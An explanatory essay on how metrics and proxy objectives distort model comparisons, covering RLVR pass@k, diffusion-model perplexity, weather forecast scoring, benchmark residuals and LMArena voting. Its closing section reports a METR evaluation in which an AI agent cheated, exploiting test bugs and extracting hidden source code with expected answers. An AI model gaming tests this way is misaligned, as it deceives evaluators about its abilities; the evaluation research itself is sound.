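*BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL plateaued after about 3,000 steps, with further training raising its average maths score only from 61.7 to 62.0. Sampling 512 answers per problem instead of 16 brought further gains, including 1.5 points on programming, where continued ProRL gained 0.7. However, an average score can rise without the model becoming able to solve any new problems.

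Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why ordinary RLVR does so little for pass@256. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

When p, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, is close to zero, pass@256 rises 256 times as fast as p. When p is 1/8, it rises less than a trillionth as fast as p. RLVR often samples about eight answers per problem, so a problem that gets even one correct answer probably has a pass@256 near 100% already. Most of the training goes to such problems. It can hardly raise their pass@256, but it continues to make the model's answers more alike.

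In their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the loss comes from the way developers usually apply RLVR rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

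They also found that during ordinary training the model began to solve some problems the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, though it stopped solving a larger number of others. The total number of problems solved can therefore fall while the model still learns something. But a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model could probably have solved some of the newly solved problems with more attempts.

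### Are the crossings real?

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still called the debate unresolved in February 2026. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, then questioned whether the crossings were real. The estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead calculates a 95% confidence band for the whole curve of differences between the trained and base models, and accepts a crossing only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

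Of nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing several models. The other curves may still cross, since a small loss is hard to detect with 1,000 problems.

The limit on answer length also affected the results. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and base models ran out more often. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, its RLVR-trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossing at this limit, a crossing without statistical support at 16,000 tokens, and one with statistical support at 32,000. The tight limit had favoured the trained model because it cut off base-model answers that would have been correct.

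Yang therefore collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, and allowed 32,000 tokens. DeepScaleR fell behind its base model between 11 and 61 attempts. The ProRL model, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, fell behind its base model between 12 and 63 attempts, so prolonged training did not prevent this on these problems. The results did not show that two RLVR models with 7 billion parameters fell behind their base models within 128 attempts.

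Yang then looked at individual problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. The ProRL model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training raised the solve rate on hard problems. The loss at large k came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model could solve but on which the trained model converged on one wrong answer. A few such problems matter because reducing the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.01% cuts the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 92% to 2.5%.

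In a controlled experiment with 3,000 new problems, Yang trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and remained behind at 4,096. A version fine-tuned on example solutions stayed ahead throughout.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) describes conditions under which such a loss is unavoidable. Suppose a base model uses two strategies equally often. One solves 70% of problems and the other solves the remaining 30%, so the model has a 50% chance on every problem. If training makes it use the more successful strategy 80% of the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 62%, but its chance on the other strategy's problems falls to 20%. The trained model still solves more problems than the base model with two attempts (78% to 75%), but fewer with three (84% to 88%).

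Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. The curves must cross if this drop affects the hardest problems, but otherwise they may not. Liu presents the theorem as settling the dispute, but nobody has shown that the strategies of real language models are this specialised. The experiments also mostly use models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest systems, which developers train with far more computation.

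### Comparing text generators across temperatures

A text generator can also improve on one metric by producing less varied output, even though writing has no single correct answer. Developers use the *temperature*, T, to control how varied the output is. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Lower temperatures usually produce better but less varied text.

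*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) compares ordinary language models with text GANs by sampling from each model at many temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. A GAN (generative adversarial network) trains a generator to produce text that a second network can't distinguish from human text. Comparing the models only at their default settings is inconclusive if one produces better text and the other produces more varied text. With the full curves, if one model has higher quality at every level of diversity, it is the better model. If the curves cross, the choice depends on whether the user cares more about polish or variety.

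On every metric studied, ordinary models trained to predict the next token offered a better trade-off than the GANs. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) repeated the temperature sweep with a newer GAN and found a much smaller gap. The GAN was slightly better on a measure that compares embeddings of generated and real text, but another pair of measures suggested that the ordinary model's text was more diverse.

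Yue and colleagues tested whether their trained models did worse than the base models at large k only because each trained model's answers were too similar to one another. They raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's (from 0.6 to 0.9 on one benchmark). This improved pass@k slightly, but the trained model still fell behind the base model, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap.

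### Generative perplexity and entropy

The likelihood of a diffusion language model is usually known only as a bound, so developers often report *generative perplexity*. The model generates text, and a separate judge model, often GPT-2 Large, calculates the perplexity of that text. A low value means the text is predictable to the judge model, which is supposed to be a sign of quality.

The average log loss under the judge can be split into two parts:

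E[−ln p_judge(x)] = H(model) + KL(model ‖ judge)

H is the model's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its texts are, and KL measures how far its distribution is from the judge's. A model can lower the total by writing more like the judge or by writing less varied text. The total is lowest for a model that always writes the one text to which the judge assigns the highest probability.

Some published comparisons have accidentally used samplers that act as if the temperature were lower. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng et al., 2024) traced part of the good scores of masked diffusion models to rounding. The samplers add random noise to each token's log probability and pick the token with the highest total. With 32-bit numbers, the noise cannot take its largest values, so improbable tokens are picked less often than they should be, much as they would be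 at a lower temperature. Using 64-bit numbers corrects this. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) reports both the flawed and the corrected scores so that readers can compare new models with old results.

*Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) produced the problem deliberately by discarding all tokens below a minimum probability. With a cutoff of about 10⁻⁷, generative perplexity was around 90, similar to published values for small models. As the cutoff rose, perplexity became suspiciously low and the text became repetitive. The judge did not penalise this repetition, which a human reader would notice at once.

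The usual safeguard is to report *unigram entropy* as well. If a text of length L contains token j a total of Lⱼ times, its unigram entropy is

−Σ (Lⱼ/L) ln(Lⱼ/L)

Eight different tokens have an entropy of 2.08, while two tokens repeated four times each have an entropy of 0.69. A fair comparison plots generative perplexity against entropy over a range of temperatures and compares the models where their entropy is equal. Suppose model A has a generative perplexity of 40 at an entropy of 5.2, and model B has 60 at 5.5. If lowering B's temperature brings its entropy down to 5.2 and its perplexity to 35, B is better at that level of diversity, even though A had the lower perplexity at the original settings. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a simpler version of this method, raising its model's temperature until the text is about as varied as that of the competing diffusion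 models.

Small differences in entropy can matter. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) found that slightly lowering the temperature substantially improved generative perplexity with only a minor loss of entropy. Unigram entropy is also a limited measure of diversity. Because it is computed on one text at a time, a model that wrote the same well-varied article every time would have normal unigram entropy. Shuffling a text's words would not change its unigram entropy either. *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a case where generative perplexity was low, at about 11, but the output was less similar to human text as measured by MAUVE. The output's entropy was slightly higher than the baseline's, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem.

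### Choosing between crossing curves

For pass@k, Cover@τ shows when one model will lead at every number of attempts. Dragoi and colleagues prove that

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

The weights are equal across all thresholds for k = 1 and shift towards thresholds near zero as k grows. They are never negative, so a model whose Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold also has at least as high a pass@k for every k. The converse does not hold. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while a second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The first model's pass@k is at least as high for every k, but the second has the higher Cover@τ at every threshold above 0.5.

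Liu proves that two models' pass@k curves cannot cross more times than the lead in Cover@τ switches between the models as τ rises. In the invented example with 60% and 90% of problems, the base model leads in Cover@τ at thresholds up to 0.3, and the tuned model leads above that. The lead switches once, so the pass@k curves can cross only once, and they do so between three and four attempts.

Which model is the right choice depends on how it will be used. Someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer should use the tuned model, which is right 60% of the time, compared with 27% for the base model. A programmer who can run every attempt against reliable tests should use the base model if they can make at least four attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that search through many candidate solutions. Repeated attempts help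 these systems most on problems where the correct answer is possible but not the most likely one, and help little where the model's most likely answer is already correct.

Pass@k assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of wrong ones, and the user keeps the first answer it accepts. With no limit on attempts, the base model's share of correct answers is

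0.9 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f)

This is 81% if the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. If the checker accepts more than about 21% of them, the base model falls below the tuned model's 60%, no matter how many attempts the user makes.

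## Weather forecasts: comparing learned and physics-based models

A weather model can reduce its error by predicting a smoother map, much as a text generator can improve its generative perplexity by producing less varied text. This has led to a dispute over how to compare physics-based and learned weather models. Physics-based models calculate how the atmosphere will change by solving its equations of motion. Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, usually to minimise squared or absolute error. Researchers rank both kinds by *root mean squared error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Physics-based models are not fitted to a loss function in this way, so only the learned models have RMSE, or a closely related measure, as their proxy objective.

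Learned weather models are usually compared with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Among the learned models, GraphCast was trained on squared error and Pangu-Weather on absolute error. Gneiting and colleagues describe another complaint, that researchers usually compare learned models with the raw output of physics-based models, even though weather services statistically correct that output before publishing it. The learned models might benefit from correction too.

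### Why squared error rewards a blurred storm

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit any of four coastal towns. That town will have winds of 20 metres per second, and the other three will stay calm. One forecast predicts that the storm will hit one particular town, another predicts no storm, and a third predicts winds of 5 metres per second in all four towns.

| Forecast | Average squared error | RMSE |
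|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s at one town | 150 | 12.2 |
| No storm | 100 | 10.0 |
| 5 m/s at every town | 75 | 8.7 |

The first forecast puts the storm at the wrong town three times out of four, and its wind speeds are then off by 20 metres per second both at that town and at the one the storm hits. The third forecast scores best because it gives the mean wind at each town, although it describes weather that cannot happen.

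The first forecast's RMSE is √2 times the third's. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1974 derivation of the same ratio for real forecasts made far in advance. The derivation compares a single run of a perfect model with the average of a perfect *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that represent the different ways the weather could develop. The paper concludes that any model claimed to make better single forecasts at long lead times does so by artificially reducing their variance.

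### Potential CRPS

To remove this advantage, Gneiting and colleagues score the information in a forecast instead of the number itself. Their measure is based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the proper scoring rule for whole distributions that also appeared in the repair example. Besides the integral given there, it has an equivalent form that is easier to calculate by hand:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

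X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution F, and y is the outcome. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second adjusts for the forecast's spread. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

For each model, the evaluator takes one weather variable at one place and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and then proceeds as follows:

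1. Collect the forecasts x₁, …, xₙ and the outcomes y₁, …, yₙ. Two forecasts a day for a year give about 730 pairs.
2. Convert every forecast into a probability distribution by *isotonic distributional regression*. This method finds the distributions with the lowest average CRPS on these same pairs, subject to the rule that a higher forecast can never lower any quantile.
3. Average the CRPS of the resulting distributions F̂ᵢ:

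PC = (1/n) Σ CRPS(F̂ᵢ, yᵢ)

The result is the *potential CRPS*, in the same unit as the outcome.

Suppose a model forecasts 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees on four days, and the temperatures turn out to be 11, 15, 13 and 18. The forecast rises from the second day to the third but the temperature falls, so the regression pools those two days and gives each a 50% chance of 13 degrees and a 50% chance of 15. It gives the first day a 100% chance of 11 degrees and the last day a 100% chance of 18. The CRPS is zero on the first and last days and 0.5 degrees on the other two, so the potential CRPS, which is the average over the four days, is 0.25 degrees.

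A model that forecast 20, 24, 28 and 32 degrees would get the same score, because the regression uses only the order of the forecasts. Potential CRPS therefore does not change under any strictly increasing transformation of a model's output. It also has fixed bounds:

0 ≤ PC ≤ (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The score is zero only if the outcome is a non-decreasing function of the forecast. Its upper bound is the score for giving every day the same distribution, made up of all the observed outcomes. A model that always forecasts the same number receives this score. Dividing the score by the bound and subtracting the result from 1 gives a skill between 0 and 1. In the four-day example, the bound is 1.44 degrees and the skill is 0.83.

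Given enough repairs, Model A from the repair example would beat Model B on this measure whether A reported medians or means. Like train-before-test, the method measures potential performance.

### Four forecasts with the same information

Gneiting and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. A weather state W is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 10, and the outcome follows a skewed (gamma) distribution that depends on W. Four models receive W as input. One outputs W itself, and the other three output the mean, the median and the 90% quantile of the outcome given W, respectively.

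| Reported number | RMSE | Absolute error | 90% quantile loss | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each of the last three models performs best on the loss that matches its target, as the theory of consistent scoring functions predicts. All four models have the same potential CRPS because each reported number rises whenever W does.

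When the same four outputs were used to predict the square of the outcome, the 90% quantile scored best on all three ordinary losses, only because it tends to be the largest of the four. The four models again tied on potential CRPS, at 118.

### WeatherBench

WeatherBench is a public collection of forecasts and reference data for comparing weather models. Gneiting and colleagues first applied their measure, potential CRPS, to the original 2020 edition, using three-day-ahead forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 kilometres above sea level. HRES and two coarser physics-based models clearly beat a neural network and a linear regression on both potential CRPS and RMSE. Potential CRPS therefore doesn't automatically favour learned models.

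The second edition, from 2024, includes GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. For the cleanest comparison, the researchers used versions of both that start from the same *analysis* as HRES. An analysis is an estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given time, calculated from observations and a model. They also scored the forecasts against this analysis. The forecasts covered air pressure, temperature and wind near the surface in 2020, at five lead times from one to ten days. GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS in all 15 combinations of variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but did worse on temperature.

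GraphCast keeps its lead when both models are treated equally, so the lead does not come only from scoring the mean against a model that outputs something else.

But smoothing can bring another benefit, which the isotonic regression only partly removes. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, both independent and standard normal. A perfect learned model outputs the predictable part. A perfect physics-based model, run once, outputs the predictable part plus a random draw of the unpredictable part. Their RMSEs are 1 and 1.41, and their potential CRPS values are 0.56 and 0.69, so the physics-based model's disadvantage falls from 41% to 22%. Some disadvantage remains because the random part changes the order of the model's forecasts, and the regression cannot restore the original order.

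The HRES results are consistent with this. At lead times of seven and ten days, HRES's potential CRPS was worse than the actual CRPS of the European centre's ensemble, which combines 50 physics-based forecasts. At one day, when more of the weather is predictable, HRES's score was slightly better.

### Lagged ensembles

Brenowitz and colleagues use a design that averages out much of this randomness. A *lagged ensemble* combines forecasts for the same moment that started at different times. Theirs has nine members, started 12 hours apart. The ensemble for a five-day forecast contains runs with lead times of three, three and a half, and so on up to seven days. Some runs start after the nominal starting time, so the method can evaluate past forecasts but can't produce forecasts in real time. The researchers compute the CRPS of the nine members and the RMSE of their average.

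When single forecasts of temperature and pressure patterns above the surface in 2018 were scored by RMSE, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both beat the physics-based model HRES, and GraphCast's margin grew with lead time. The three models were virtually tied on both RMSE and CRPS when scored with lagged ensembles, which group forecasts started at different times but valid for the same time. Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for one variable at many lead times. Averaging nine HRES forecasts smooths them, so GraphCast's own smoothness is no longer much of an advantage. That smoothness also makes GraphCast's ensemble vary too little for its level of error, which CRPS penalises.

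A further experiment links this lack of variation to training. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned it on its errors up to three days ahead. Brenowitz and colleagues fine-tuned another learned model, SFNO, in the same way, lengthening the training forecasts in stages from one six-hour step to eleven. Each extension lowered the RMSE of single forecasts, but the CRPS of the lagged ensemble improved much less because its members became increasingly alike. In this case, bringing the training objective closer to RMSE mostly improved RMSE.

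The near-tie does not contradict the WeatherBench result, because the two studies cover different variables and years and measure different things. Potential CRPS suits someone who will correct a single forecast using past errors. A lagged ensemble tests whether a model would work well as part of an ensemble.

Gneiting and colleagues object that a lagged ensemble makes a model look too good, because some of its members have shorter lead times than the forecast the ensemble represents. Across dates, the lagged ensemble's score was well correlated with that of the European centre's real ensemble, but clearly lower. Potential CRPS came much closer to the real ensemble's score, and was even more strongly correlated with it across locations. The lagged design also requires choosing the number and spacing of members, although Brenowitz and colleagues found that the number did not affect their main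 conclusions.

### What the correction leaves out

Potential CRPS is somewhat lower than a forecaster could achieve in practice, because the isotonic regression is fitted to the same outcomes used for scoring. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, checked whether this changes the ranking. They fitted the regression for HRES and Pangu-Weather to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, then applied it to 2020. For unusually high and low values (beyond the 99th and 1st percentiles), the ranking of the two models was largely unchanged. Fitting in advance worsened both models' scores by similar amounts at most thresholds, though the effect grew at more extreme ones.

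Potential CRPS also scores each variable, place and lead time separately. In the storm example, it would not penalise the third forecast for showing a light wind at all four towns and a storm at none. Anyone who needs a physically possible map, perhaps to estimate how many towns could need help at once, has to use another test to check for that.

The choice of reference data can also matter. Developers train most learned models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 has an advantage over a real-time analysis because it uses observations from several hours after each moment it describes. When Gneiting and colleagues compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ERA5, the models' ranking for pressure and wind was generally the same whether they scored against ERA5 or the European centre's analysis. For temperature, the ranking depended on the reference,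 and at many locations the differences were not statistically significant.

### Record-breaking weather

The metric matters even more for extreme events. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Zhongwei Zhang's group compared HRES with three learned models on record heat, cold and wind. The learned models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record. Zhang's group concluded that such models are structurally limited in forecasting conditions beyond their training data.

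That study measured errors only when a record had occurred. Statisticians call the resulting problem the *forecaster's dilemma*, because a model that predicts records too often is credited for its correct warnings but not penalized for its false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that even a perfect forecast of the mean would underestimate events selected for being extreme, and that the underestimate would grow as the events became more extreme. The growing errors are therefore weak evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

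Zhang later co-authored *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026), which tests several metrics on the same forecasts. The paper evaluates HRES and three learned models over land in 2022, starting all four from the same analyses and scoring them against those analyses. It defines a record as any value outside the range for that place and month between 1979 and 2017. The table shows the results for heat.

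| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly forecasts more records but also raises many more false alarms, so the ranking depends on how the two are weighted. When the researchers scored only cases where a record occurred, HRES was generally best. They also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts false alarms but ignores cases where both forecast and outcome stay below the record. The penalty is a² if the outcome is a degrees above the record and the forecast a degrees below it, and 3a² if the positions are reversed. On this measure, HRES was considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best.

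A threshold-weighted version of potential CRPS gave a more even result. HRES did best at short lead times, but Aurora and GraphCast did better on cold records at medium and long lead times. Biegert and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between metrics to calibration. The models contained similar amounts of information about records, except that Pangu-Weather consistently had the least.

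Their results also limit the earlier finding about GraphCast. Over all weather, not just records, HRES scored slightly better than every learned model at a lead time of one day, even on potential CRPS. On the 2020 WeatherBench data, scored against ERA5, GraphCast did better than HRES on threshold-weighted potential CRPS for every variable, type of record and lead time. The year, region and reference data all differ between the two comparisons, so it is unclear which accounts for the change.

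None of these metrics is right for every user. Ignoring false alarms rewards exaggeration, but a health service for which an unexpected heatwave is far worse than an unnecessary warning would not want false alarms to count three times as much as misses. It could instead issue a warning whenever a learned model's forecast comes within a few degrees of the record, after checking how often similar forecasts were followed by a new record in the past.

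### Comparing ensembles directly

Some learned models now produce ensembles, which researchers can compare with physics-based ensembles without converting either. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing ensembles is the fair test for extremes, because HRES (the European centre's single run) and a model trained on squared error forecast different quantities. As an example, they show that HRES has a much lower RMSE on heat records than the average of the centre's ensemble, even though both use the same physics. HRES is simply the warmer of the two more than 80% of the time.

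One study compared the European centre's physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble improved its score by 14%, so the lack of correction explains only part of the gap. WeatherNext 2 was trained on CRPS, which is closely related to the Brier score, but WeatherGen was trained on a different objective and also beat the physics-based ensemble, so a match between training objective and metric can't be the whole explanation. Van Velthoven and colleagues likewise found that four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, though their advantage on wind shrank for more extreme records.

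The choice of reference data can still change the ranking. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 cases of record heat in the European centre's analysis and 622,799 in ERA5, with only 317,268 in common. Each learned model did best when scored against the dataset it had been fitted to. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, which had been adapted to the centre's analysis, clearly won when scored against it. When scored against ERA5, they lost to the physics-based ensemble on the Brier score for records three days ahead. In 2020, a version of WeatherGen's underlying model trained only on ERA5 won when scored against ERA5 but did badly against the centre's analysis.

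Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the 2022 forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Both analyses incorporate data from these stations, but none of the learned models had trained directly on that data. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records three days ahead by 10%, and WeatherGen improved it by 7%. These improvements were less than half as large as when the models were scored against the analysis they had been adapted to.

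## Released models: benchmark profiles, human votes and scoring rules

Researchers who compare weather models usually know which loss each learned model was trained on. Evaluators seldom know how developers trained the leading language models, and often can't fine-tune those models to make their preparation equal. They then have only the released models' scores to work with. They may be able to tell from those scores that one company's models do unusually well at coding, as we would expect if the company had specialised in it, but not whether the company trained them on more code or on similar tests, or whether the test software happened to suit them.

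### Ability scores and residuals

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model m one ability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 known scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

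A *residual* is the actual score minus the predicted one. Suppose a model has an ability of 2.0 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2. The predicted score is σ(1), or 73%, so a model that scores 83% has a residual of 10 points. If a company's models have positive residuals on one kind of test and negative ones on another, the company may have specialised.

The predictions were good for most benchmarks with many scores, except SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and GeoBench, which involves images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and less for multimodal tasks, while Google DeepMind does the reverse. They cite an analysis of nearly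 the same data that found a second component, which combines strong coding with weak vision and maths. This second component may reflect differences in preparation as well as ability, unlike the single component that Zhang and colleagues found after equal fine-tuning.

A negative residual does not necessarily mean a weakness. Suppose there are only two benchmarks, weighted equally, and a model with an ability of 2.0 has had practice worth an extra 0.4 units on one of them. The fit estimates its ability at about 2.2, so its score looks too high on the practised benchmark and too low on the other, even though it performs at its true ability there. With 38 benchmarks, each one has less influence, but a family that excels at several coding tests will still look somewhat worse at everything else.

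Residuals also miss any tuning that models share. Let F be the units of ability that model m gains on benchmark b from being fitted to it, so that its score is really

σ(α_b · (C_m + F_mb − D_b))

If F is the same for every model on a benchmark, the fit makes the benchmark look easier than it is, and if F is the same for one model on every benchmark, the fit makes that model look more able than it is. Neither case leaves a residual. When most developers tune their models to the same test, a model that wasn't tuned to it stands out and appears to underperform.

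The researchers also tested directly for tuning to well-known benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated each model's ability once from this group and once from the others, with one benchmark in both groups to connect the two scales. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, or roughly a fifth of a year's progress for leading models, which improve by about 0.55 units a year. The gap is not statistically significant, since random divisions of the benchmarks produced one at least as large about 20% of the time.

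This result doesn't rule out widespread tuning. Developers can publish a score on a test they didn't train for, and the data leave out systems built for one benchmark. As before, the fit can also absorb much of a boost that all models share.

### Human votes

Human votes can have this problem too, even though people judge the replies themselves. Developers train models on human preferences, usually through learned reward models, so votes can be a metric that some of the competitors were fitted to.

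*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, InstructGPT. The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on replies written by contractors, then used reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

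For those customers, the small model was the better product as released. But the larger model, GPT-3, had been trained only to continue text, and often did so when a user wanted an answer, so the result did not show that the small model knew more or could solve harder problems. When GPT-3 received the same kind of tuning, it was ahead again. Preference training also lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, although mixing in some of the original training made the drop smaller.

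The best-known ranking by votes is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The ranking assumes that model A beats model B with probability σ(s_A − s_B), where s is a model's strength. Voters tend to favour long and heavily formatted replies, so in 2024 the operators introduced a correction known as *style control*:

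P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · z)

Here z is the difference in style between the two replies, such as in length or in the use of headings, lists and bold text, and γ is the effect of style on votes, estimated from all the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the greater length of its replies adds 0.50 to the log-odds. With equal style, the log-odds would be −0.09, and A would win only 48%. When the operators first applied the correction, length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena made the corrected ranking its default in 2025.

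Style control adjusts for measured features of style, such as length, but a reply may be longer because it explains more, and the correction then removes some of the credit it deserves. Style control also does not correct for other ways of pleasing voters, such as flattery. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made a similar correction to the choices of a language-model judge, which raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected ranking is therefore closer to that of voters, who are themselves biased towards length.

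Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on LMArena and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. These companies also received far more of the voting data than others. In an experiment, adding arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test made from similar prompts, without a comparable gain on MMLU.

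LMArena's operators replied that any developer could submit several versions and that the ranking showed scores only for publicly released models. They also disputed some of the paper's figures, including the share of open models. In their view, testing before release helps developers find the version people like best.

Part of this dispute is about random error. The highest-rated of 27 versions will probably look better than it is, as with the best of many checkpoints. Fresh votes on the released version remove that advantage, but not one gained by training on arena data, because the model really has learned to please these voters. That may be useful to someone choosing a chatbot, but it is poor evidence of general ability. The released version must also be the one that people voted on. Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s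 AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Votes still have these limits in 2026. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) describes LMArena as vulnerable to biases in who chooses to take part. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids votes altogether, mainly because collecting them is expensive. *Beyond Leaderboards* accepts that votes are informative about open-ended chat, but points out that they cannot show whether a model has migrated a database correctly. It checked 216 pieces of migrated code against a real database and could confirm only 108 as correct.

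### Time horizons and cheating

The scale of a metric affects how far apart two models seem. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine one software engineer who checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible, and another who wants the agent to complete the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate. The first engineer's metric cannot exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any metric with an upper limit, the gap between a cheap model and an expensive one eventually shrinks to zero, even if the computation behind the expensive one grows exponentially faster.

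Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 1%, and their successors have rates of 1% and 0.01%. The accuracy gap has shrunk from 9 points to about 1, but the ratio between the error rates has grown from 10 to 100. Whether the gap or the ratio matters depends on the user's needs.

The second engineer's metric resembles the *50% time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

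| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, solving 40 honestly, failing 20 honestly and cheating on the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 80% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

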